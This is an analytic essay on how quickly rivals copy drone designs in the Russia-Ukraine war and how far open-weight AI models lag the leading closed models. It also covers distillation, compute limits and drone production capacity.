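Estimates of the pace vary widely. CEPA cites analysts who put the development cycle at a few weeks. Ukrainian and NATO experts told an electronic-warfare conference that equipment needed upgrading about every eight weeks, according to Breaking Defense. Molloy, drawing on interviews, also describes a pace of weeks. Euronews (2026) reported that Ukrainian teams had cut their design and deployment cycles from months to weeks, and also quoted a warning that drones bought now would be obsolete in twelve months.

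These numbers measure different things. The clearest example of "weeks" is a Geran that Ukraine shot down on 15 October 2025. A component inside carried an installation date of 8 October, so the drone had reached the battlefield within a week of leaving the factory. That was the time needed for delivery, and Russia took longer to design a response to a new defence. Ukraine's interception rate against Gerans rose from 77 percent in February 2024 to 97 percent in May, and a document that appears to be a Russian technical report attributed this to a flaw in an anti-jamming antenna. By January 2025, eight months after the peak, Gerans were flying with a redesigned antenna. Further versions followed in March and about three months after that. In early 2026 a Ukrainian air force official claimed that jamming and deception could still stop nearly half the Gerans in some night attacks.

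Changes took longer still to reach the whole force. In November 2023 Ukrainian forces found a Geran with an improvised communications device taped to the outside. Russia had a standard version by early 2025, and almost all Gerans carried one by June, nineteen months after the first sighting. A later radio network spread much faster. It was first used in summer 2025 and was in every series by early 2026.

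| Innovation | Response | Time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shahed-136, delivered to Russia in August 2022 | Russian-modified production in 2023 | About a year | Good: wreckage and a known contract |
| Shahed-136, first wreck in Ukraine in September 2022 | First American LUCAS squadron in late 2025 | 39 months, or 18 from the proposal | Good: official dates and a participant's account |
| Russian fibre-optic drones, August 2024 | Ukrainian copies | Six months for the best units, a year or more for others | Fair: interviews and press reports |
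| Russian fibre-optic drones, August 2024 | Reliable countermeasure | None after 18 months | Fair: analysts' judgement |
| Peak in Ukraine's interception of Gerans, May 2024 | Redesigned Russian antenna | Eight months | Mixed: dated wreckage, uncertain cause |
| Russian jet drones in quantity, summer 2026 | Ukraine halves the share that gets through | About five months | Fair: Ukrainian military figures |

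The table probably overrepresents successful innovations, because analysts remember those. Bondar and Errera mention devices that turned up on a Geran once or twice and then disappeared. Some advantages never reached the front in large numbers. An article in The Cipher Brief argued that Russia had learned to spot Ukrainian innovations and spread countermeasures before Ukraine could produce the innovations at scale.

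### Russia's year and Ukraine's recovery

At the end of 2025 many observers thought Russia was ahead, including Kirichenko (2025) in *Russia has learned from Ukraine and is now winning the drone war*. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* linked Russian advances in several eastern sectors to drones that could attack supplies behind the front. Specialised Russian units also hunted Ukrainian drone pilots. Even so, *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026) concludes that Russia struggled to turn its growing ability to suppress Ukrainian forces into decisive breakthroughs.

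The war's momentum changed in February 2026, when Ukraine retook 78 square miles in five days. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn attribute this largely to more drones, and say Ukraine kept gaining ground that spring. By then Ukrainian drones were hitting radars, jammers and supply routes 30 to 100 kilometres behind the front. Losing radars and jammers made it harder for Russia to stop the next attack. In July, *How Ukraine Put Russia on the Backfoot* (Kofman, Massicot and Evans, 2026) also credited Ukraine's use of drones at all ranges with the change in momentum.

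This is reasonable evidence that drones helped, but it does not isolate their effect. Seventy-eight square miles is about 0.03 percent of Ukraine. *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Zagorodnyuk, 2026) reports that in the same month Ukraine restricted Russia's use of the Starlink satellite network on long-range drones, so Russia may have lost ground partly because it lost a service that a foreign company controlled. Horowitz has also argued for years that precise mass is transforming war, so confirmation from someone less committed to that view would be useful.

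Russia's 2025 lead eroded in less than a year. Ukraine copied Russia's fibre-optic drones, but much of its recovery came from renewing its own advantage with medium-range drones, a different class of weapon. Neither country has kept a lead throughout the war. Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, describes each as ahead in some areas and behind in others. A simple capability gap between one leader and one follower is a poor description of this war, because an army can be a year behind on one drone and six months ahead on another. Several short, overlapping leads may partly cancel out, which could help explain why the front has moved so little despite so much innovation.

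### What war does to the pace

Much of this speed comes from the war. Each side collects the other's wreckage every day, learns within hours whether a change worked, and has urgent reasons to use unfinished equipment. Bondar and Errera contrast this with American rules, which treat a weapon in service as a finished product and require formal approval to modify it. Modern War Institute's *The Menace of Misunderstanding* makes a similar point about an exercise in which Ukrainian participants used massed drones to disrupt poorly adapted NATO forces. Those forces had not yet had to learn what the Ukrainians had learned in combat.

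Russia took one year to copy the Shahed and the United States took 39 months, which fits this explanation, although Russia also had Iran's help. The American figure is probably the better guide to how long a rival at peace could take to copy a cheap design, even if that rival is rich and has access to the wreckage.

War speeds up the leader as well as the follower. If war doubles the leader's rate of improvement and halves the time the follower takes to copy each new system, the leader stays as far ahead in capability as before, but it has half as long to use each system before the follower has it too.

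### Has any of this revolutionised war?

Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) published the most systematic sceptical case, *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, just as Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine was beginning. They tested three common claims: that drones favour the attacker because they slip past air defences, that they let weak states match strong ones, and that they make close combat unnecessary. They argued that air warfare is a contest between hiding and finding, in which aircraft that fly carelessly get shot down. Drones can be jammed because they are radio-controlled, they need skilled people and costly supporting systems, and troops on the ground can hide from them. In Libya, Syria and the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, they found that air defences, jamming and skill explained more of the outcome than the drones did.

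The study covered only medium-altitude, long-endurance drones weighing more than 600 kilograms, such as the Turkish TB2, and not the small, cheap ones that Ukraine and Russia would soon use by the million. Later evidence about small drones therefore cannot simply refute the study, but it has weakened the broader conclusion. Molloy reports that small drones cause about 80 percent of battlefield casualties in Ukraine, and a country with a much smaller military budget than Russia's has used them to hold off a larger army. The study's claim that drones would not by themselves favour the attacker has held up better. Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026) concludes that they have pushed the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East towards stalemate. Artillery and infantry are still necessary, and the cycle of jamming and fibre-optic cable is a good example of a contest between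 hiding and finding.

Part of the remaining disagreement is over what "revolution" means. Calcara and colleagues asked whether drones could overturn the balance between attacker and defender or between strong and weak. For Zagorodnyuk, a war can be revolutionary even if it ends in stalemate, as long as it forces armies to change how they organise and fight. He says armies have had to change: infantry disperse into small groups, supply vehicles are in danger far behind the front, and controlling the air at high altitude no longer means controlling it just above the ground.

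In *America's Drone Delusion* (2025), the airpower specialist Justin Bronk accepts that small drones have transformed infantry combat and that the US Army is behind, but he objects to planning for a war with China on that basis. In Ukraine, thinly spread armies face each other across more than 600 miles of front, neither controls the air, and both lost many of their best armoured units early on. Those conditions suit cheap, short-range drones. A war in the Pacific would depend much more on aircraft, warships and long-range missiles. China has the world's largest drone industry but is buying many crewed aircraft and large warships. Bronk fears that if the United States puts too much into drones, it could lose its remaining edge in the systems that would decide such a war. He adds that many Western-made drones failed in Ukraine because of jamming and harsh conditions.

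Iran's attacks in 2026 showed that Shaheds could strain American and Gulf defences far from Ukraine. But the Shahed is a long-range weapon, so the attacks do not show that a quadcopter would be useful across an ocean. Horowitz told Altman that drones like LUCAS could complicate China's defences and should supplement missiles such as the Tomahawk, not replace them. Horowitz and Bronk both want a mix of cheap and expensive weapons, and differ mainly on how much of the budget should go to the cheap ones.

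Bronk's argument is about usefulness, but a Pacific war might also slow copying. China could refuse to sell parts, and fallen drones would be harder to recover. Russia and Ukraine fight over land, where engineers can collect them. In the Pacific much of the wreckage would fall into the sea, so the United States might take much longer to copy Chinese designs than Ukraine took to copy Russian ones.

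## How fast do followers reach the leading AI models?

Over the past two years, the best open-weight AI models have usually been two to ten months behind the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Russia and Ukraine have copied each other's drones roughly as quickly, but their engineers can see how a captured drone works, while AI developers rarely see a rival's weights and have to train their own models until they score as well on the same tests. The lag therefore depends a great deal on which tests are used.

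Most measurements of the lag compare open-weight models with closed ones. Chinese developers such as Moonshot (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and DeepSeek make most of the leading open-weight models, so people often use the open-weight lag to estimate the Chinese lag. The two can differ, because a Chinese company may keep its best model closed and an American company may publish its weights.

### Measuring the lag

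The usual way to measure the lag is to give many models the same tests and find when a closed model first matched an open-weight model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

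Kimi's lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so it is shortest on release day. Among earlier flagship models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B started 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures how far followers lag behind the leading models using an index that combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions and tasks). In October 2025, it put the average lag at three months. In May 2026, it put the average since January at four months, or eight points on the index, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag, about six months, for one model. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates that model, released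 in June 2026, level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

Some measurements cover hacking, which matters more to a military rival than exam questions do. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests of models on 70 short tasks and in simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. In the networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It had previously measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight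 models released between January and September 2025.

On Epoch AI's own cyber index, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the leading models in October 2026, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *Open-weight models*, Epoch's list of findings, reports a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test about assembling IKEA furniture.

| Measured by | Date | Open-weight model | Test | Lag |
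|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Average of the leaders | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Average of the leaders | General index | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General index | 6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Nearly 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Leading models | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
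| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 93 days |

### Why the answers differ

The estimated lag probably depends most on the choice of test. Anyone can read the questions in a public benchmark, so a developer can train on them by accident or build practice tasks that closely resemble them. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on a public benchmark of software repair and a private one that asks models to rewrite programs in a different language. GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent to GPT-5.5's 81 on the public test, but 42 to 78 on the private one. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, had placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which implies a lag of about two months or less. CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on the private test, which implies a lag of more than four months. The two tests measure somewhat different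 skills, so tuning to the public test may not explain all of the difference.

A comparison of scores on 17 benchmarks in spring 2026 supports the same conclusion. The researchers divided each benchmark into score levels, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between a closed model first reaching each level and an open-weight model doing so. Open-weight models were about four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. Some flaws in the comparison may exaggerate the lag. Not all the private tests were completely private. For example, OpenAI had access to part of one maths test, which could have raised the scores of closed models. Testers also often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose faults can lower the scores. Even so, the lag nearly doubles on the private benchmarks, which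 is a good reason to distrust the shortest estimates.

The lag may be even larger in ordinary use. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on the tests they selected, but they preferred Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to the better software around Fable and partly to the limits of benchmarks.

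The scores are also imprecise. In Epoch AI's data from May, Kimi K2.6 has 151.6 points, less than Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out five months earlier. If Kimi's true score were two points lower, GPT-5 would have matched it more than eight months earlier. If it were three points higher, the first closed model to match it would have come out only two and a half months earlier. Epoch's uncertainty range, 148.4 to 159.3, allows for either. Averaging over several models helps, but the difference between average lags of three and four months is too small to establish a trend.

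People can disagree about when a follower has caught up, even when they look at the same models. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. DeepSeek-R1 matched it on several benchmarks in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Cloutier and colleagues required a match on a combined score, which DeepSeek achieved only with an updated R1 in May, so they put the lag at 8.5 months.

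All these comparisons use models that the public can buy or download, and leading developers often have better ones. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They add that Anthropic released Claude Fable to the public only 114 days after it finished training its Mythos model, even if that training ended as early as mid-February 2026. If a 114-day delay also applied to Fable 5.1, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag on release day would be nearly six months instead of two. That is an upper estimate, because Moonshot must also have had its model for some time before publishing it.

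Finally, the measurements look backward. They give the time since the leader was where the follower is now, while a strategist wants to know when the follower will be where the leader is now. Suppose the leader is *G* points ahead and improves by *a* points a month, while the follower improves by *b* points a month. Then:

backward lag = *G* ÷ *a*

forward lag = *G* ÷ *b*

Suppose the gap is 30 points, the leader gains 10 a month and the follower gains 6. The leader had the follower's current score three months ago (the backward lag), but the follower will need five months to reach the leader's current score (the forward lag). The two lags are equal only if both sides improve at the same rate. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's comparison with 368 points, and nobody can yet say when an open-weight model will reach that score. AISI gave a similar warning in July, when GLM-5.2 had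 matched the closed models of the previous winter. That result was little guide to how soon others would match the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

### Three ways to catch up with a tenth of the compute

The short lags are surprising given how unequal the resources are. Developers train and test AI models on specialised chips, and in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on this computing power, or compute, as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho considers three ways for a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute to keep up: find better methods first, adopt the rival's methods, or train on the output of the rival's models. Only the first could put the follower ahead. Each reduces the follower's disadvantage only if it helps the follower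 more than the rival.

Ho thinks richer companies are more likely than poorer ones to innovate faster, although scarcity does push companies to find savings. DeepSeek developed a way to reduce the memory a model uses and a cheaper method for training models to reason. A company with small training runs can also take a chance on an unproven idea, since a failure costs less. But testing ideas takes compute too, and developers use most of the compute they buy for experiments rather than the final training run. Some inventions also save more for companies that train larger models. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. Ho notes that Google and OpenAI developed many of the most important ideas, including transformer-based language models and models that reason at length.

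Picking up a rival's ideas works better, and often just knowing that something is possible helps. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published limited information about it. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, sometimes with several times less compute. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-R1 used about a tenth as much compute as o1, though it calls the o1 figure speculative.

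Even a follower that learned every secret on release day would have to train a new model. Ho supposes this takes three months, during which the leader improves further. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests they have a lot to work out for themselves. Leaders also take ideas from followers, most easily when a follower publishes its model. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open-weight models.

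### Distillation

The most effective of the three routes seems to be distillation, training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions through its ordinary paid service, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's weights, and it avoids much of the expensive trial and error that went into producing good answers. Drones have no close equivalent, because a workshop can't learn to build a drone just by watching it fly.

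DeepSeek openly trained several smaller Qwen models, made by Alibaba, on the output of its own model, DeepSeek-R1. The scores Ho cites are for AIME and MATH, two sets of competition maths problems, and GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. "Active parameters" are the ones a model uses to produce each piece of text.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
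| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

A distilled model with a fifth of the active parameters loses less than five percentage points on MATH but more than 22 on GPQA, where the smallest model scores not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Without distillation, a developer would need several times more compute to match the distilled models' scores on GPQA, and at least hundreds of times more on MATH. Measuring only maths would therefore greatly overstate how well distillation works.

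The evidence on broader ability is patchy. Olmo 3, an American open-weight model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text, but distillation was only one part of its training and so explains at most a sixfold saving in text. OpenAI made its smaller "mini" models by distilling larger ones, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. On other tests, especially of factual knowledge, the mini models do considerably worse. Ho tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute a company needs severalfold across a broad range of abilities.

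Distillation does not take much data. A developer can distill R1 with about 4 billion tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. But a leader can withhold its best model or sell it only to selected customers. To reason well across many kinds of work, a model also needs large-scale practice of its own, which a follower has to pay for. Ho judges that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap by several times, and that the three routes together probably do not close it.

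Companies with something to gain have made stronger claims. Anthropic, which sells closed models and has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from Claude, says Chinese developers have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in American export controls and through large-scale distillation. On Ho's estimates, distillation could be important, but much of the progress has other causes.

### Is the lag stable?

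Whether followers are gaining on the leading models depends on where one starts counting. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and find that, in each era, open-weight models matched the first leading closed model in about half the time it had taken in the era before. In the latest era, that of models that carry out long tasks on a computer, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. But this trend rests on only three data points and is sensitive to the choice of starting model. Starting from GPT-5.2 instead gives a lag of six months. The comparison of 17 benchmarks shows a different trend. The lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and grew afterwards, on both public and private tests.

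Leaders have also sped up. According to Cloutier and colleagues, the average time between major releases at the leading companies fell from 120 days in the second era to 51 in the third. At those rates, leaders would have made about two further releases in the eight and a half months DeepSeek took to match o1-preview, and nearly three in the 4.8 months Moonshot took to match Opus 4.5. The comparison is crude because many of those releases were minor. Still, it is a good example of a standing lead, since followers matched each model sooner but were no closer to the leading models.

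The cyber results show no clear trend either. AISI's estimate of the lag fell from six to ten months in 2025 to four to seven by July 2026, and Epoch's figure in October was six to seven. The October figure may look worse partly because it includes time since the open model's release. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say the best open-weight model "today" matched closed models from six to seven months earlier, but GLM-5.3 had been out since August at the latest. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in an Anthropic post, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that GLM-5.3 was good at building complete cyberattacks unaided. Mythos Preview had been the first model to do this, five months earlier. Anthropic has an interest in warning about open-weight rivals, but Epoch's measurement is consistent with its account. The leaders did not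 keep a lasting monopoly on the jump in capability beyond which AISI could not project in July.

If progress speeds up, followers can stay the same number of months behind while the capability gap grows. This may have happened in the autumn of 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 on Epoch's index, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November that Fable 5.2 had scored 174. That eight-point gain took about ten weeks, whereas the eight points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 had taken more than eight months. The comparison is rough because the scale seems to have shifted between editions, and one large jump doesn't establish a trend. Still, a follower three months behind in December was probably further behind in ability than one three months behind a year earlier.

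Reports in late November indicated that the lag was about to grow. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the companies, reported that Z.ai had missed its November target for its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. A US rule that took effect on 19 November also restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in foreign data centres. Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost that access completely. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months.

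A nine-month lag is plausible on simple arithmetic. If Moonshot were the only follower and released a model every six months, each starting two months behind, its lag would grow to eight months before the next release and average five. With twelve months between releases, the lag would grow to fourteen months and average eight. Other companies' releases would shorten these lags, while slower training could make each new model start further behind.

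These are forecasts made within weeks of the new rule, and some of the people quoted may want to influence that rule. Three days before the Business Times report, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters that it says performs as well as models with two to three trillion. The lags measured in early December do not yet show a break from the earlier trend.

Over a longer period, compute may matter more than any one rule. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Ho wrote in April that the lag was unlikely to shrink much within two or three years. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, had suggested that the gap might be widening.

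AI could widen the gap further by speeding up AI research. A leading company can use its best model to develop the next one before anyone else has access, and with more chips it can run more copies. Ho thought in April 2026 that the benefit was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and that this would probably change within a few years. In a September interview, *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026), Epoch's Jean-Stanislas Denain said that what OpenAI and Anthropic had published was not strong evidence of an imminent, self-sustaining acceleration. The evidence Denain found most striking was that OpenAI's researchers were doubling their spending on its coding tool every month. Fable 5.2's unusually high score came later and would be expected if such an acceleration had started, but a larger training run could also produce it. Followers can also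 buy access to the leaders' released models for their own research, so only the benefit from unreleased models and extra chips would widen the gap.

### If the leaders slowed down

A lag of three or six months is also weak evidence of what followers could do by themselves. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish two sources of Chinese progress. The first is China's own chips, researchers and data. The second is the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, purchased training materials and the use of American models in research. If American companies deliberately slowed down, the lag would change very differently depending on which source drove Chinese progress.

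A simple model shows why. Suppose the leader improves by 10 points a month and the follower is 40 points behind, so the backward lag is four months. The follower keeps pace, so it must also be gaining 10 points a month. It gets some of them from its own work, and the rest by learning from the leader, which is easier when there is more left to learn. If its own work contributes *h* points a month and it closes the gap *G* at a rate *k* by learning, its progress is:

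*h* + *kG* points a month

An imitator with *h* = 0 and *k* = 0.25 gains 0.25 × 40 = 10 points a month. A largely independent follower with *h* = 8 and *k* = 0.05 also gains 8 + 0.05 × 40 = 10 points a month. Both now lag by four months, and no benchmark could distinguish them.

If the leader stopped improving, the imitator would still be about 15 points behind after four months, and would get closer without overtaking. The independent follower would catch up after about four and a half months and then pull ahead. If the leader halved its pace instead, the imitator would slow down too and settle at the same four-month lag, while the independent follower would still overtake the leader.

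*America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow AI development alone, notes that people who want a treaty with China often fear that China would overtake a country that slowed down, and that people, sometimes the same ones, also attribute Chinese progress to copying American models. These beliefs are in tension, because if the second were entirely true, slowing American models might slow Chinese ones too, and no treaty would be necessary.

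The truth is probably between the two cases, but it is hard to say where. The delay to GLM-5.5 suggests that Z.ai relied on distillation for at least some of its progress. DeepSeek's inventions, and the American products built on Chinese models, suggest that Chinese companies also contribute substantial work of their own. Both *h* and *k* could also change, since a government that saw its rival slow down might spend much more on its own research. The restrictions of November 2026 offer a partial test. If they hold, and Chinese models keep improving at the same rate through 2027, then more of the progress was homegrown than Anthropic's account suggests.

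## Once a design is copied, does the advantage pass to whoever can produce and run the most?

The advantage largely passes to whoever can produce and run the most, because expanding production has taken longer than copying designs. Russia and Ukraine have usually needed six months to a year to copy each other's new drones, but two to three years to go from small batches to mass production. According to Just Security, the United States has reproduced the Shahed drone, but nobody has reproduced Ukraine's system of competing firms, frontline testing and constant revision. A lead in cheap weapons could therefore continue after any one design is copied, and belong to whichever state has the most factories and parts or, for AI, the most chips.

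### Output, capacity and targets

Published figures on drone production mix what factories have made, what they could make with enough money and parts, and what governments hope they will make.

| Drones | Made or delivered | Capacity | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian first-person-view | About 3 million in 2025 | Over 8 million a year in early 2026 | 20 million a year, all types |
| Ukrainian long-range | About 300 a day in August 2026 | Unknown | 1,000 a day |
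| Russian long-range, including decoys | About 10,000 a month in October 2026 | Unknown | 1,000 a day, Geran-2 alone |
| American one-way attack | Over 1,300 delivered to the Middle East command in 2026, by early November | Unknown | 300,000 low-cost drones of all types |

Ukrainian companies made between 3,000 and 5,000 first-person-view drones in 2022 and about 3 million in 2025, according to Just Security. The Australian Army Research Centre gave 4.5 million for 2025, but Ukraine had said it would buy that many that year, so the figure may be a plan rather than a count. In late November 2026, РБК-Україна's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* put 2026 output at 8 to 9 million, which would mean manufacturers were using nearly all their capacity.

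The totals for all types of drone are less certain. In July, President Zelensky said that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and could double that with foreign support (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). A month earlier, *Цьогоріч Україна виготовить близько 10 млн дронів, але можемо подвоїти цю кількість* (Костенко, 2026) had reported the same number as a forecast for the end of the year. The headline of *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) is misleading because the figures cover one state agency's purchases rather than national production. The agency received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025, an increase of almost 270 percent, and ordered 5.5 times as many. For long-range drones, *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (Militarnyi,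 2026) gives both the output and the much higher target.

Russia's best-known production figure is also a target. Horowitz and Kahn wrote in March 2026 that Russia was aiming for up to 1,000 Geran-2 drones a day. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, had put actual output at 404 Shahed-type drones a day, according to DroneXL. NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes* reported an October estimate by Ukrainian military intelligence that Russia was making about 10,000 drones a month, or 330 a day. That total included unarmed decoys and reconnaissance drones, and only about 2,000 a month, or fewer than 70 a day, were Geran-2s. Russia was far below its target partly because it had switched much of its production to faster jet-powered drones over the summer.

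Estimates of Russia's jet drone production range from 2,000 a month, in UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled*, to 4,000, from NV. UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000* reports that Russia went from experimental models to 3,000 a month in about two and a half years. Launches provide a rough check on these estimates. Ukraine's military counted 1,126 jet drones in the week of 22 to 28 November, a pace of about 4,800 a month. Russia could not sustain that pace for long by making 2,000 a month, so the higher estimates are more plausible unless it had built up a large stockpile. Ukraine's prime minister had warned that Russia could launch 6,500 that month, which is more than the highest estimate of monthly production, according to Myronyshena (2026), in *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November*.

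It is unclear how many LUCAS drones the United States can make. In March 2026, the Pentagon's chief technology officer said the military had only dozens and had not reached full-rate production, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD's arsenal of LUCAS drones 'in the dozens' amid their combat debut*. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026) reported the same day that this was about to change. By 4 November, the Pentagon had delivered more than 1,300 one-way attack drones to its Middle East command that year, according to Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). The announcement doesn't specify how many were LUCAS drones, and the factories may be able to make many more than were delivered.

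Horowitz and Kahn predicted that the United States could scale up LUCAS within months if it invested enough. It went from dozens to perhaps a thousand in eight months, which is progress, but by NV's figures Russia makes 1,300 long-range strike drones in about a week.

The larger American numbers are plans. Forecast International's *LUCAS* (2025) describes a wider programme to buy 300,000 low-cost drones for $1 billion and eventually cut the price to as little as $5,000 each. Even at that price, $1 billion would buy only 200,000. In October 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asked for $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). In November a robotics company won a $9 million contract to show that it could build LUCAS drones at remote sites (Altman, 2026, *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic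 Micro Factories*).

### What holds output back

Ukraine's arms industry was making about four million drones a year while running at only 60 percent of capacity for lack of funds, according to Ohio State University's *Cheap Weapons, Expensive Consequences*. Ukraine spends about 40 percent of its economic output on its military and Russia spends 7.5 percent, but Russia still spends more than twice as much in total. Yet Just Security estimates that Ukraine makes six to nine times as many drones per working-age person as Russia does. A smaller state can therefore compete on numbers for a while by devoting much more of its economy to production, especially if allies help to pay. But manufacturers need funding they can plan around. Powers reports that in October 2026 Ukraine had not yet used €15.4 billion of the EU defence support available to it by the end of the year.

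Labour is another constraint. More than 120,000 computing and engineering professionals have left Ukraine since 2022, and one large defence company in Kyiv has over 700 technical vacancies. Russia has been recruiting 12,000 North Koreans for its Shahed factory, according to DroneXL.

A shortage of materials can limit production of even a simple design. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) describes leaked documents about a Russian carbon-fibre plant that could supply another 28,000 drone bodies a year and raise output of Shahed-type drones by 78 percent by 2029. If both figures describe the same increase, output started at about 36,000 drones a year, or 100 a day, well below Ukrainian officials' estimates. The documents may use an older baseline or count fewer models. Either way, Russian planners seem to have expected a shortage of airframe material to limit production for years.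 A cable shortage similarly made fibre-optic drones expensive.

China has the most control over supplies. Just Security reports that almost 89 percent of Ukrainian drone producers depend on Chinese components, and the supply has been tightening since 2023. *Small Unmanned Aerial Systems Production by the Millions* (Gonzalez, Rhodes and Bert, 2025), a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, examines what the United States would need to make a million small drones a year. China makes 70 to 80 percent of the world's drones. The largest of the nine American manufacturers on the Pentagon's approved list can make 4,000 a month, and the American industry also depends heavily on Chinese parts. The thesis identifies batteries and semiconductors as weak points. Motors are another, because they need strong permanent magnets, and China makes roughly nine-tenths of the world's supply of the most common kind.

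China has already used this position. In October 2024 it imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker, which had to ration batteries to one per drone while it looked for new suppliers. In April 2025 China began to require licences for exports of several rare-earth elements and the magnets that contain them. Neither measure stopped American drone production, but the United States was at peace and needed only a few thousand drones a month. It would need far more if China cut off supplies during a war.

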